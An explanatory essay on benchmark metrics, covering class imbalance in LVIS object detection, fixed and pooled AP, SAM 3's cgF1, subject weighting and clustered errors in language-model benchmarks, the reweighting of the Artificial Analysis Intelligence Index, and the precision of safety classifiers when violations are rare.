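Suppose agent P finishes 20 of 100 tasks and achieves nothing on the others, while agent Q gets halfway through all 100. P leads by 20% to 0% on full completion, but Q leads by 50% to 20% on partial credit. P is the better choice for someone who wants to use the results without changes. Q's score of 50% doesn't mean that it saves half the labour. It may be more useful to someone who plans to finish the work, but only if the unfinished part is easy to find and takes less effort than starting again.

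Full completion is a valid estimate of how often an agent meets every requirement in the test. Partial credit is better for locating failures and for tracking progress before agents can complete any task. But it can be misleading in safety-critical work, where the missing step may be the one that prevents harm. OSWorld 2.0 checks some tasks separately for harmful side effects, such as an agent publishing a project that still contains a secret access key.

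The share of supported claims estimates how far a reader can trust a single statement from an answer, but it is a poor measure of the answer as a whole. An answer with one safe, true statement scores 100%, so *Beyond Precision* (2026) also measures factual recall, the share of the important facts that the answer includes. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) adds that a list of separate claims can't show whether the answer orders and groups them correctly. Equal weights can also hide a serious error, as when a medical answer with 19 true claims and one dangerously wrong dose scores 95%.

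## Rare classes in object detection benchmarks

A benchmark that averages average precision (AP) over classes gives a class with three test objects the same weight as one with thousands. This causes little trouble in COCO, whose 80 classes are nearly all common. In LVIS, which has 1,203 classes, equal weighting makes the score depend on the size of the test set and on how many detections a model may submit per image.

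### Why more photographs bring more rare classes

Gupta and colleagues took the classes for LVIS from what annotators found in the photographs, whereas COCO's builders chose theirs in advance. Each annotator marked one object of a class that nobody had yet marked in the photograph and picked its name from a long list, or skipped the photograph if they found nothing to add. A photograph was finished after three skips. The team ran this stage twice and kept only the classes that annotators had named in both runs.

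Gupta and colleagues found 977 classes in the first 5,000 photographs, with a median of 9 objects per class. Annotating more photographs adds examples of these classes, but it also uncovers classes that were too rare to show up before. A class that appears in one photograph in 10,000 has a 39% chance of turning up in a sample of 5,000. In a sample of 57,000 it will almost certainly turn up, but only in about six photographs, so the dataset gains another class with very few examples.

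LVIS sorts its classes by the number of training photographs they appear in: rare (1 to 10), common (11 to 100) and frequent (more than 100). About three quarters of the classes were rare or common when the training set had 57,000 photographs, and two thirds still are in version 1, which has 100,000.

Frequent classes would have taken up most of the annotators' time, so Gupta and colleagues also capped each class's positive set (the photographs in which annotators outline all its instances) at 1% of the dataset, or about 1,640 photographs. They expected no class to make up more than about 3% of the objects.

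Negative sets also have a target size of 1%, so a class at the cap has about as many negative photographs as positive ones, while a rare class has hundreds of times more negatives than positives. Extra negatives lower scores slightly because they give a detector more chances to raise false alarms. When the team simulated the design on COCO and increased the negative photographs per class from 50 to 5,000, AP fell by about 2 points.

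### Equal weight for unequal classes

The counts below are for the validation set of LVIS version 1 and come from *Evaluating Large-Vocabulary Object Detectors* (Dave, Dollár and colleagues, 2021).

| Group | Classes | Objects per class | Share of classes | Share of objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 337 | 3.6 | 28% | 0.5% |
| Common | 461 | 28.4 | 38% | 5.3% |
| Frequent | 405 | 569.0 | 34% | 94.2% |

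Rare classes thus account for up to 28% of the average with 0.5% of the objects. (Their actual weight is probably somewhat lower, because a class with no validation objects has no AP and drops out.)

Scores for such small classes are very noisy. Recall illustrates this more simply than AP. If a detector has a 50% chance of finding each object, its measured recall for a class with one test object is either 0% or 100%, with a standard deviation of 50 points. The standard deviation falls to 17 points with 9 objects and 2 points with 569.

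Averaging over classes removes much of this noise. If the errors are independent, the mean over 1,203 one-object classes has a standard deviation of 1.4 points. Gupta and colleagues rely on this averaging. Their test server returns only the overall AP, partly because the AP of a single rare class is unstable. The mean over the 337 rare classes would have a standard deviation of 2.7 points, so small differences in rare-class AP are less reliable than equally small ones in overall AP.

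Training also adds noise to the scores. When the team trained one detector five times, the standard deviation was 0.2 points for overall AP and 0.8 points for rare-class AP.

### AP rises as the test set shrinks

Gupta and colleagues found that the same detector tends to get a higher AP on a smaller test set. Averaging over many classes doesn't remove this bias, because the errors all go in the same direction.

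They demonstrated this with a simulated classifier. Each test item belonged to the class with a probability fixed for each run at between 0.1% and 10%. The classifier gave each item a random score from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on +1 for items in the class and on −1 for all others. The researchers calculated AP for test sets of different sizes, averaging over 300 trials. At every class frequency, AP was highest in the smallest sets, then fell and levelled off as the sets grew. Scores modelled on a real classifier gave the same pattern, as did a real detector's results on COCO's toasters, cats and dining tables.

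A likely reason is that AP uses the precision at each hit, and every hit counts towards its own precision. A classifier that ranks one photograph of a dog and one of a cat at random has an AP for dogs of 1 if the dog comes first and 0.5 if it comes second, so its average AP is 0.75. With two of each, the average over the six possible orders is 0.68, and with thousands of each it approaches 0.5, although the ranking is random in every case.

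On LVIS, Gupta and colleagues scored one detector on random parts of an early test set of 20,000 photographs:

| Photographs | AP | Rare | Common | Frequent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 24.8 | 11.5 | 25.5 | 30.1 |
| 10,000 | 22.1 | 10.5 | 22.9 | 29.2 |
| 15,000 | 20.8 | 10.0 | 21.7 | 28.9 |
| 20,000 | 18.4 | 8.8 | 18.7 | 27.2 |

The bias explains only part of this 6.4-point drop. A larger test set also contains more of the rare classes, which are harder to detect. They made up 15.1% of the classes in the 5,000-photograph validation set and 28.2% in the test set, a change that Gupta and colleagues estimate could lower the score by about 2 points. The test set probably also contains more of the rarest classes within each group, since a small sample tends to miss them.

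The bias matters less when researchers compare detectors on the same photographs. Three detectors ranked in the same order by overall AP on the validation and test sets. On rare classes the top two switched places, scoring 15.8 and 15.6 on the validation set and 9.4 and 9.8 on the test set, but these gaps are well within the noise.

Researchers still use LVIS test sets of different sizes. *OVOD-Agent* (2025) reports results on the full version 1 validation set of about 20,000 photographs and on "minival", a popular subset of 5,000. Its method raised the rare-class AP of the detector GroundingDINO by 2.7 points on the full set and 1.6 on minival. For the other three detectors tested, the two gains differed by 0.1 to 0.6 points.

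### How a shared limit rewarded a worse ordering

A class's average precision (AP) should depend only on how a detector ranks its detections within that class. But benchmarks limit the number of detections per image to keep the evaluation manageable, and all classes share the limit, which is 100 in COCO and 300 in LVIS. A detector normally submits the detections with the highest confidence scores.

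Dave and colleagues showed with a small example that this isn't always the best way to get a high score. A detector finds two objects of class A with a confidence of 1.0 and one of class B with a confidence of 0.8. Its confidences are perfectly calibrated, so both detections of A are certainly right and the detection of B has an 80% chance of being right. The limit is two detections.

| Detections submitted | AP for A | Expected AP for B | Mean |
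|---|---|---|---|
| Both of class A | 1.0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| One of class A, one of class B | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.65 |

The detector gains 0.15 by replacing a certain hit with a doubtful one, because the mean gives B as much weight as A. With a limit of three, it could submit everything and would score 0.9 in either order. (Dave and colleagues give 0.75, which doesn't follow from their numbers.)

The same trick worked on LVIS. Dave and colleagues took the output of Mask R-CNN, a standard detector, and kept the 10,000 most confident detections for each class across the whole validation set. Only then did they apply the limit of 300 detections per photograph. This removed many detections of frequent classes and made room for less confident detections of rare ones. AP rose from 22.6 to 23.8, and rare-class AP from 12.6 to 15.5. Without any change to the model, the gain was about as large as that from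 a typical new method presented at a leading computer vision conference.

They then changed the limit itself:

| Detections per photograph | LVIS AP | LVIS rare-class AP | COCO AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18.2 | 6.5 | 37.4 |
| 300 | 22.6 | 12.6 | 37.5 |
| 1,000 | 25.0 | 16.8 | 37.5 |
| 10,000 | 26.1 | 19.8 | 37.5 |

The detector had correctly found many rare objects, but the limit on detections per image discarded them. Raising the limit hardly changes AP on COCO, because a detector with 80 classes rarely produces useful detections beyond its first 100.

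Another test confirmed that the classes were competing for places under the limit on detections per image. Raising the limit from 300 to 5,000 added 3.4 points of AP when Dave and colleagues scored the detector on all 1,203 classes, but only 0.5 points when they scored it on rare classes alone.

### Gains that shrank under fixed AP

A limit of 5,000 detections per photograph would solve most of the problem, but it would make the result files about 15 times as large (37 GB instead of 2.4 GB). Dave and colleagues proposed a correction, now known as fixed AP, that needs less storage. It scores the 10,000 most confident detections for each class across the whole dataset, with no limit per photograph, and only doubles the file size. Fixed AP resembles their trick but can't be exploited in the same way, because each class has its own allowance, so suppressing one class no longer helps another.

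They used fixed AP to retest several existing methods for rare classes. Three are loss functions, the formulas that penalise a model's mistakes during training. The table shows the change relative to the same Mask R-CNN baseline, averaged over three training runs. The last column is for pooled AP, explained below.

| Change to the detector | Old AP | Fixed AP | Pooled AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equalization loss | +1.7 | +0.6 | +0.3 |
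| Balanced group softmax loss | +2.2 | +0.3 | +0.4 |
| Federated loss | +2.4 | +0.8 | +2.2 |
| Extra score for "any object here" | +0.9 | −0.2 | +0.6 |
| Normalised classifier | +0.9 | +0.8 | +0.1 |
| Final layer retrained with balanced classes | +1.3 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| Larger network (ResNeXt-101) | +3.9 | +3.2 | +3.4 |

Under the fixed AP, the larger network keeps most of its gain, but the three loss functions lose most of theirs. The loss functions had made the detector more confident about rare classes relative to frequent ones, so more detections of rare classes fitted under the detection limit. Balanced group softmax beat equalization loss under the old AP and trails it under the fixed AP, although a gap of 0.3 points may be due to chance.

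The results reverse more clearly for methods of choosing training photographs. Class-aware sampling picks a class at random and then a photograph that contains it, so rare classes appear more often in training. It scored 0.8 points higher than picking photographs at random under the old AP, but 1.3 points lower under the fixed AP.

The methods can still help. With a stronger detector, the federated loss added 1.7 points of fixed AP, down from 3.2 under the old rule.

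### Pooled AP and confidence across classes

Fixed AP has its own weakness, because it does not measure how confidences compare between classes. A detector could give every banana a confidence above 0.5 and every person one below 0.5 without lowering its score. Someone who set a single threshold of 0.5 would then see the bananas but none of the people.

Dave and colleagues therefore suggested pooled AP as an additional measure. It matches detections to objects within each class as usual, but then puts the detections of all classes into one list and calculates a single AP from it. To score well, a detector has to rank its correct detections of any class above its false alarms for every other class.

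Pooled AP is a micro average, so frequent classes dominate it. Repeat factor sampling, which uses images containing rare classes more often during training, raised fixed AP by 2.7 points but left pooled AP almost unchanged (−0.1).

Dave and colleagues also tried to improve pooled AP by calibration, which adjusts the confidences in each class to match how often the detections are right. The best methods raised pooled AP from 27.8 to 29.5. One of them, Platt scaling, lowered pooled AP for the rare classes from 16.1 to 13.1 even though it raised the overall figure. They had fitted the adjustments to the training photographs, where a rare class may have only a handful of examples. When they fitted them to the validation set instead, as an upper bound, pooled AP for the rare classes rose to 22.2.

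Fixed AP suits a comparison of detectors across many classes, and pooled AP suits an application that applies one threshold to everything.

### SAM 3 and a vocabulary of 50,000 phrases

Open-vocabulary detectors accept class names as text, so their classes don't have to come from a fixed list. Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025), in *SAM 3*, describe a model from Meta that outlines every object matching a short phrase such as "yellow school bus". They report fixed AP on LVIS but use a different metric for their own benchmark, SA-Co, which has 207,000 phrases.

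The Gold part of SA-Co has 51,800 phrases and 15,800 images. Annotators checked each image against only some of the phrases, for a total of 168,900 image-phrase pairs. In 84.4% of the pairs, nothing in the image matches the phrase. Many of these negatives are deliberately difficult, such as "pink flamingo" for a picture of a pink rose.

Carion and colleagues argue that AP is unreliable with so many phrases, because most appear only once in the test set and noise dominates the average. The upward bias of AP in small samples seems a bigger problem, since averaging over thousands of phrases would cancel much of the noise but not the bias. Only about 26,300 pairs are positive, so at least 25,000 phrases never match anything. These phrases have no AP, so a class average would ignore any false alarms they caused.

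Another objection is that AP doesn't test whether a detector works at a fixed confidence threshold, as most applications require. SA-Co's metric therefore counts only detections with a confidence above 0.5. It multiplies two scores:

cgF1 = 100 × pmF1 × MCC

The first factor, pmF1, measures how well the model finds and outlines objects in the positive pairs. It pools the hits (TP), false positives (FP) and misses (FN) from all these pairs, calculates

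F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

and averages the result over ten IoU thresholds. The other factor is the Matthews correlation coefficient. It reduces each pair to the question of whether the object is in the image at all, and any detection counts as a yes:

MCC = (TP · TN − FP · FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

Here the four counts are of image-phrase pairs. MCC is 1 if every answer is right and about 0 if the model is guessing.

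Suppose a model answers 90% of positive pairs and 90% of negative pairs correctly. Among 1,000 pairs with 160 positives, roughly Gold's proportion, it has 144 true positives, 16 false negatives, 84 false positives and 756 true negatives. Its MCC is therefore 0.70. If its pmF1 is 0.60, its cgF1 is 42.

MCC also depends on the share of negatives. In Silver, another part of SA-Co, 94% of the pairs are negative. The same model would have an MCC of 0.54 there, although its balanced accuracy would still be 90%. SAM 3 scores 54.1 on Gold and 49.6 on Silver. Its pmF1 is nearly the same on both (66.1 and 65.2), so most of the difference comes from MCC (0.82 and 0.76). The larger share of negatives in Silver may explain some or all of the drop in MCC.

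These are the results on Gold, with pmF1 as a percentage:

| System | pmF1 | MCC | cgF1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 77.0 | 0.94 | 72.8 |
| SAM 3 | 66.1 | 0.82 | 54.1 |
| OWLv2, partly trained on LVIS | 42.0 | 0.57 | 24.6 |
| DINO-X | 55.2 | 0.38 | 21.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.1 | 0.29 | 13.0 |

DINO-X finds and outlines objects better than OWLv2, but ranks below it because it is worse at telling whether the object is there. The human score reflects how well annotators agree. Carion and colleagues collected three sets of outlines for each positive pair and compared the two most similar. They also scored each model against the set that best fitted its answer. On the pairs with three annotations, comparing two annotators at random instead lowers the human score from 76.2 to 55.5, which implies that many phrases are ambiguous.

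The choice of metric can also reverse a ranking on LVIS itself. The same version of OWLv2 scores higher than another detector, LLMDet, on fixed AP (43.4 to 36.3) but lower on cgF1 (29.3 to 35.1). Fixed AP measures how well a detector ranks its predictions within each class, whereas cgF1 measures how usable its predictions are at one confidence threshold.

Testing on negative pairs also shows the effect of training on difficult negatives. In a smaller experiment, adding 30 difficult negatives per image to the training data raised MCC from 0.44 to 0.68 but pmF1 only from 62.4 to 62.8, so a test with only positive pairs would have missed almost all of the improvement.

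Some tests of 3D detection still give the detector only the names of classes present in the image, so it can't produce a false positive for an absent class. *OV3D-Bench* (2026) criticises this practice and instead uses the vocabulary of the whole dataset. It also scores a box's position separately from its class name. *OVEarth-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for Earth observation, replaces AP with a pooled F1 and scores queries for absent objects separately.

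LVIS's frequency groups are also still used, for example in *Information Density Imbalance in Visual Object Detection* (2026). Open-vocabulary research commonly leaves the 337 rare classes out of training and treats them as "novel" in the test, as *NoOVD* (2026) does. *Text-Guided Modality Correction for Open-Vocabulary Object Detection* (2026) uses rare-class AP as its main measure on LVIS. By Dave and colleagues' counts, rare-class AP is based on only about 1,200 objects in the validation set.

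## The mix of subjects and sources in capability benchmarks

Benchmarks for language models have common and rare subjects, much as LVIS has common and rare classes. About a tenth of the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, are on professional law, so that subject counts about six times as much towards plain accuracy as it would if every subject counted equally. Only 19 of the 198 graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond are about biology. In SWE-bench Verified, nearly half of the 500 coding tasks come from a single project, Django.

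*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) describes 2,500 difficult questions written by subject experts. Mathematics accounts for 976 of the 2,158 text-only questions (45%), and biology and medicine for 222 (10%), according to *ReThinker* (2026). A 10-point improvement in mathematics therefore raises a model's text-only score by 4.5 points, while the same improvement in biology and medicine raises it by 1. These shares probably depend more on how many suitable questions the builders could find than on how important each subject is.

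Most of these tests are becoming less important for evaluating the strongest models. *Humanity's Last Exam* reported that leading models already scored above 90% on MMLU. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests language models, combines the results in its Intelligence Index. It dropped MMLU-Pro, a harder adaptation of MMLU, from the index in January 2026. It removed GPQA Diamond in September and replaced Humanity's Last Exam in October with HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. It still uses a short multilingual version of MMLU outside the index. SWE-bench Verified is not among the index's nine current tests.

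### The same answers with a different mix

HLE-Diamond has 500 reasoning questions and 500 knowledge questions. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 78% on reasoning, but 58% and 50% on knowledge. Because the halves are the same size, the micro and macro averages agree, at 68% for Opus 5.5 and 64% for Astra. With a different mix, only the macro average would stay the same. These are the micro averages:

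| Share of knowledge questions | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 76.0% | 75.2% | 0.8 points |
| 50% | 68.0% | 64.0% | 4.0 points |
| 90% | 60.0% | 52.8% | 7.2 points |

Astra is no better than Opus 5.5 on either of the two kinds, so no mix of them could put it ahead. But the mix determines whether Opus 5.5's lead looks negligible or large, and the builders chose an even split.

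The effect on MMLU is usually smaller, because law makes up a tenth of its questions. If a model scored 72% in law and 92% in every other subject, its micro average would be 90.0% and its macro average 91.6%. A difference of this size could reverse the order of two closely matched models, but not of two models ten points apart.

### What 19 biology questions can show

GPQA Diamond has 19 biology questions, so each is worth 5.3 percentage points of the biology score. A model that answers 15 correctly scores 79%, and the 95% interval for its accuracy on similar questions runs from 57% to 91% (by Wilson's formula, which works well for small samples). Even if a model answered all 19 correctly, its true accuracy could be as low as about 85%, at the one-sided 95% level.

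Fifteen correct answers are enough to show that a model does better than guessing, since each question has four options. They are much weaker evidence of its ability in biology as a whole, which also includes skills that a multiple-choice test can't measure, such as carrying out an experiment.

Comparing two models is even harder. Suppose one model answers 15 questions correctly and another answers the same 15 plus three more. Only those three questions distinguish them. If the models were equally good, there would be a 25% chance (2 × (1/2)³) that the same model got all three right and the other got all three wrong. For this probability to fall below 5%, one model would have to win at least six questions and lose none, a lead of 32 points.

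Giving biology more weight makes the overall score less precise. In a macro average over physics, chemistry and biology, the 19 biology questions would count for a third of the score. If a model's accuracy is 80% in all three subjects, and the other 179 questions are split about equally between physics and chemistry, the standard error (the typical error due to the choice of questions) rises from 2.8 points to 3.7. About 70% of the variance then comes from biology. Someone who wants equal weights would do better to write more biology questions first.

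### Why questions from one source are not independent

These calculations assume that each question is drawn independently. Tasks from the same software project aren't independent, because they share code and conventions. An agent that handles Django's code and conventions well has an advantage on all the Django tasks, so another Django task adds less information about the agent's general coding ability than a task from a new project.

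Clustered standard errors account for this, and Miller recommended them for language-model tests in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024). Let s_i be the score on item i, s̄ the mean score and n the number of items. Then

ordinary standard error = √(Σ_i (s_i − s̄)²) / n

clustered standard error = √(Σ_c (Σ_{i in c} (s_i − s̄))²) / n

where c runs over the clusters, such as software projects or reading passages. The clustered formula adds up the deviations within each cluster before squaring them. If a model does unusually well on a whole cluster, the deviations reinforce one another and the standard error grows.

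Suppose a test has 20 passages with five questions each. A model answers all five correctly on eight passages, three on four passages, two on another four and none on the last four. It scores 60%, an average of three correct answers per passage. The passages deviate from that average by +2, 0, −1 and −3, and the squared deviations add up to 8 × 4 + 4 × 0 + 4 × 1 + 4 × 9 = 72. The clustered standard error is √72 / 100, or 8.5 percentage points, compared with 4.9 by the ordinary formula. The 100 questions are about as informative as 33 independent ones.

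Large clusters can lose most of their information even when their items are only weakly related. If the scores on n items from one source have a correlation of ρ with each other, the items provide as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.05, 230 Django tasks would be equivalent to about 18 independent tasks, and adding more Django tasks could never raise that number above 20. This adjustment applies to claims about software projects in general. For a claim about Django alone, the tasks don't have to be clustered by project.

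Repeated attempts at a question also form a cluster. CritPt v2, a physics test in the Intelligence Index, has 40 questions, and each model attempts every question five times. In October, GPT-6 Astra scored 72% and GPT-6.1 Sol 69%. Astra's standard error is between 3.2 and 7.1 points. It would be 3.2 if the 200 attempts were independent, and 7.1 if Astra always succeeded or always failed on a given question, because the repeats would then add no information.

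A more extreme case is AA-Briefcase, which tests office work on long business projects. Its 91 tasks come from only four fictional projects, and the tasks in each project share files. The clustered formula would have to estimate the variation between projects from four numbers, which is too few for a reliable estimate. AA-Briefcase nevertheless accounts for 15% of the index.

### How GPT-6 Astra dropped from 61 to 53

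A composite index also assigns a weight to each test, and these weights need not be proportional to the number of questions. AA-Omniscience, which tests factual knowledge and whether a model avoids making up answers, has 3,000 questions and 15% of the weight. CritPt v2 has 40 questions and 10% of the weight, so each of its questions counts 50 times as much as one in AA-Omniscience.

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, the model scored 61 on version 4.1.1 of the Artificial Analysis index, the same as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Six days later, it scored 53 on version 4.3 (Artificial Analysis, *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1*, 2026). Other leading models' scores also fell. The older score for Claude Opus 5 comes from August, when Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 4.1.1.

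| Model | Version 4.1.1 | Version 4.3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66 | 53 | −13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 51 | −12 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61 | 53 | −8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61 | 47 | −14 |

Astra went from two points behind Opus 5 to two points ahead, and caught up with Fable 5.1. The drop in its score doesn't mean the model became less capable.

Artificial Analysis (2026) published the weights for version 4.1 in June and kept them unchanged in the August update. It also lists the weights for version 4.3. The table also includes version 5, from 27 October.

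| Test | 4.1.1 | 4.3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA (tasks from 44 occupations) | 20% | 10% | – |
| AA-Briefcase | – | 15% | 15% |
| Terminal-Bench (work at a command line) | 16% | 10%, harder tasks | 10% |
| τ³-Banking (customer conversations) | 14% | – | – |
| AutomationBench-AA (work across business apps) | – | 5% | 5% |
| GDP.pdf (questions on long documents) | – | 10% | 5% |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 8% | 10% | – |
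| FrontierCode 2.0 (changes to open-source code) | – | – | 15% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science (research tasks) | – | – | 15% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 12% | 10% | 10%, HLE-Diamond |
| AA-Omniscience | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| CritPt | 6% | 10% | 10%, hard questions |
| GPQA Diamond | 6% | – | – |
| AA-LCR (reasoning over long texts) | 6% | 5% | – |

Tests that were new or had new tasks made up 40% of version 4.3 of the index. These were often hard; Astra, for example, scored 59% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 31% on GDP.pdf. By contrast, GPQA Diamond, which was removed from the index, was no longer difficult for leading models.

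Most of these changes came in version 4.2, which lasted only a few days. Artificial Analysis (2026) says it aimed to bring the index closer to real work and make it harder for developers to game. Tests with private questions or answers made up 20% of the weight in version 4.1, 40% in 4.2, 45% in 4.3 and 60% in 5. Both aims are good reasons to change a test, but the changes mean that scores from different versions can't be put on one trend line.

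### Which tests gave Astra its lead

Astra was level with GPT-5.6 Sol on version 4.1.1, 4 points ahead on 4.2 and 6 points ahead on 4.3. Multiplying the published differences between the two models by the weights shows where the 6 points came from. AA-Briefcase uses Elo ratings, which come from comparing pairs of models. Artificial Analysis now converts these ratings to a score between 0 and 1 with the formula (Elo − 500) / 2000, and the table assumes that it did the same in September.

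| Part of version 4.3 | Weight | Astra's lead over Sol | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience, avoiding false answers | 5% | 41 points | 2.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | 19 points | 1.9 |
| AA-Briefcase | 15% | about 90 Elo, or 4.5 points | 0.7 |
| AutomationBench-AA | 5% | about 9 points | 0.4 |
| GDP.pdf | 10% | 4 points | 0.4 |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | 10% | 4 points | 0.4 |

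These contributions add up to 5.9 points. Astra also lost about 45 Elo points on GDPval-AA, which would subtract roughly 0.2 points under the same conversion. More than half of its lead comes from tests that were not in version 4.1.1 or had different tasks there.

The part of AA-Omniscience that rewards avoiding false answers contributes three times as much to the gap as AA-Briefcase, although it has only a third of the weight. A test's influence on a ranking depends on its weight and on how far apart the models' scores are. A test on which every model scores about 95% has almost no influence, even at a weight of 20%. For tests scored by Elo, the conversion also matters, because dividing by 1,000 instead of 2,000 would double the effect of AA-Briefcase.

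In version 5, the gap between the leader and the best open-weights model (one that anyone can download) grew from 3 points to 12. That model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, although its developer had not yet released the weights. It was 31 points behind Opus 5.5 on HLE-Diamond and 25 points behind on Terminal-Bench-Science. These two tests make up 10% and 15% of the overall score, so they account for about 7 of the 12 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro had the highest score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, however, so someone who mainly wants command-line help might well prefer it.

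CritPt can widen a gap in this way only for models that differ on its harder questions. To make the version in the index, Artificial Analysis removed 30 questions that seven leading models had solved in every attempt, leaving 40. If Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol would also solve those 30, restoring them would raise their scores from 72% and 69% to 84% and 82%, and shrink the gap from 3 points to less than 2.

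#### Is a one-point lead meaningful?

Opus 5.5 led version 5 with 58, and Astra had 57. CritPt v2, FrontierCode 2.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science together have 242 questions or tasks but carry 40% of the weight. Based on Opus 5.5's scores on these three, the choice of tasks gives the index a standard error of roughly 0.7 to 1.3 points, depending on how similar the repeated attempts are. AA-Briefcase would add to this error. Because the two models attempt the same tasks, the error in the difference between their scores is usually smaller than it would be for independent scores. A one-point lead is still weak evidence that one model would do better on new tasks of the same kinds.

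Grading can also change a score by a point. Artificial Analysis regraded every model on CritPt v2 in November. Later that month, its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put Opus 5.5 at 59, up from 58 in October.

### Subjects are not image classes

An uneven mix of subjects in a capability benchmark is only partly analogous to class imbalance in an image benchmark. In an image benchmark, the classes are the answers, so a classifier can score well by always naming the dominant class. A language model can't raise its score by using the fact that a tenth of MMLU is about law, because it still has to answer each question. An uneven subject mix therefore can't make a model with no knowledge score well, but it can give some subjects too much weight and leave others with too few questions.

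The remedies differ too. Detectors often do badly on rare classes because they were trained on few examples, and researchers can change the training to compensate. The number of biology questions in GPQA Diamond doesn't indicate how much biology a model has read. A model's biology score, whether high or low, will be imprecise until someone adds more biology questions.

An uneven answer key is a closer equivalent of class imbalance in a multiple-choice exam. If option C were correct for 40% of the questions, a model that always chose C would score 40% without reading any of them. Shuffling the options solves that problem but does not change the mix of subjects.

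## Judges and safety classifiers when violations are rare

A judge that labels a chatbot's replies as violations or acceptable is a two-class classifier, so rare violations create class imbalance in the strict sense. Even a judge with low error rates can then be wrong about most of the replies it flags, and the violation rate it reports can be several times the true rate.

How much these errors matter depends on how the judge or classifier is used. A safety classifier that blocks replies or sends them to a reviewer has to be accurate on individual replies, while a benchmark judge only has to show which model breaks the rules more often.

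### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a safety classifier flags 90% of violations (its sensitivity, or true positive rate) and 5% of acceptable replies (its false positive rate, which is 1 minus specificity). In 10,000 replies with 100 violations, it flags 90 violations and 495 acceptable replies, so only 90 of its 585 flags are right, or 15%. With TPR and FPR for the two rates and x for the prevalence of violations,

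precision = TPR·x / (TPR·x + FPR·(1 − x))

Precision is 95% when half the replies are violations and 2% when one in a thousand is.

The same relation is simpler in odds. The odds that a flag is right equal TPR/FPR times the odds that a reply is a violation. Here TPR/FPR is 18, and at a prevalence of 0.1% the odds of a violation are 1 to 999. For half the flags to be right, TPR/FPR would have to be 999, which at the same sensitivity requires a false positive rate of 0.09% instead of 5%.

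Running a second classifier with the same error rates on the flagged replies would multiply the ratio by 18 again, raising precision at 0.1% prevalence from 2% to 24% but lowering overall sensitivity to 81%. These figures hold only if the two classifiers make mistakes independently, which is doubtful for language models trained on similar text.

### From test sets to real traffic

Safety datasets can contain a much higher share of violations than ordinary conversations do. In Aegis2.0, for example, about half of the human-labelled items are unsafe. On such a dataset, the classifier above would have an F1 score of 0.92, but in traffic with 1% violations its F1 would be 0.26.

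This calculation assumes that the error rates are the same in the dataset and in real traffic, but they may differ. If the dataset includes many harmless requests that look dangerous, its false positive rate will be higher than in traffic that is mostly recipes and homework. If the dataset's violations are more blatant than those in real traffic, the measured sensitivity will be too high.

The false positive rate on real traffic is fairly easy to check without labeling anything. If violations are rare and a classifier flags 0.3% of traffic, its false positive rate is at most about 0.3%, because every false positive is a flag. Sensitivity is much harder to check, because someone has to find the violations the classifier missed. If one in 10,000 unflagged replies is a violation, a reviewer has to read 10,000 on average to find one.

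In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) describe the same difficulty with the labelled sets developers use to test judges. Rare violations are expensive to collect, so these sets usually contain few of them. Discarding acceptable replies to restore the balance wastes costly labels, and adding violations makes the set less like the data the judge will evaluate.

### Which measures change with prevalence

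The table shows five measures for the same classifier, which has 90% sensitivity and a 5% false positive rate. MCC is the Matthews correlation coefficient, which SAM 3's benchmark also uses.

| Prevalence | Precision | Accuracy | F1 | MCC | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 92.5% | 0.92 | 0.85 | 92.5% |
| 10% | 67% | 94.5% | 0.77 | 0.75 | 92.5% |
| 1% | 15% | 95.0% | 0.26 | 0.36 | 92.5% |
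| 0.1% | 2% | 95.0% | 0.03 | 0.12 | 92.5% |

Accuracy barely changes as violations become rarer, and at 1% prevalence it is lower than the 99% that a judge would score by never flagging anything. F1 falls because precision falls. It also does not count acceptable replies that the classifier correctly passed, so its value depends on which class is treated as positive. At 1% prevalence, F1 is 0.26 for violations and 0.97 for acceptable replies.

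In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) assessed 32 performance measures against two criteria. The first is that no model should score better, on average, than one that gives the correct probabilities. The second is that a measure should either describe purely statistical performance or properly account for the consequences of each kind of error. F1 was the only measure that met neither.

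Balanced accuracy stays the same at every prevalence, so it is easy to compare across datasets but doesn't show that 85% of the flags are wrong at a prevalence of 1%. Maier-Hein and colleagues don't recommend one measure for every imbalanced dataset. They want researchers to first write down a list of properties, called a "problem fingerprint", which also covers what the application needs and what the algorithm can output. For a safety classifier, the fingerprint would have to include the expected prevalence and how harmful each type of error is.

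### The dispute over the two areas

Many classifiers give each reply a score, and their users choose the threshold above which a reply counts as a violation. Two common measures summarise performance across all thresholds. The ROC curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate, and the area under it (AUROC) is the chance that a randomly chosen violation scores higher than a randomly chosen acceptable reply. The other measure is the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which average precision estimates in object detection.

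McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, searched over 1.5 million papers and found 424 that claimed AUPRC is the better measure when classes are imbalanced. Of these, 167 cited no source for the claim, and another 135 cited only papers that don't make the claim.

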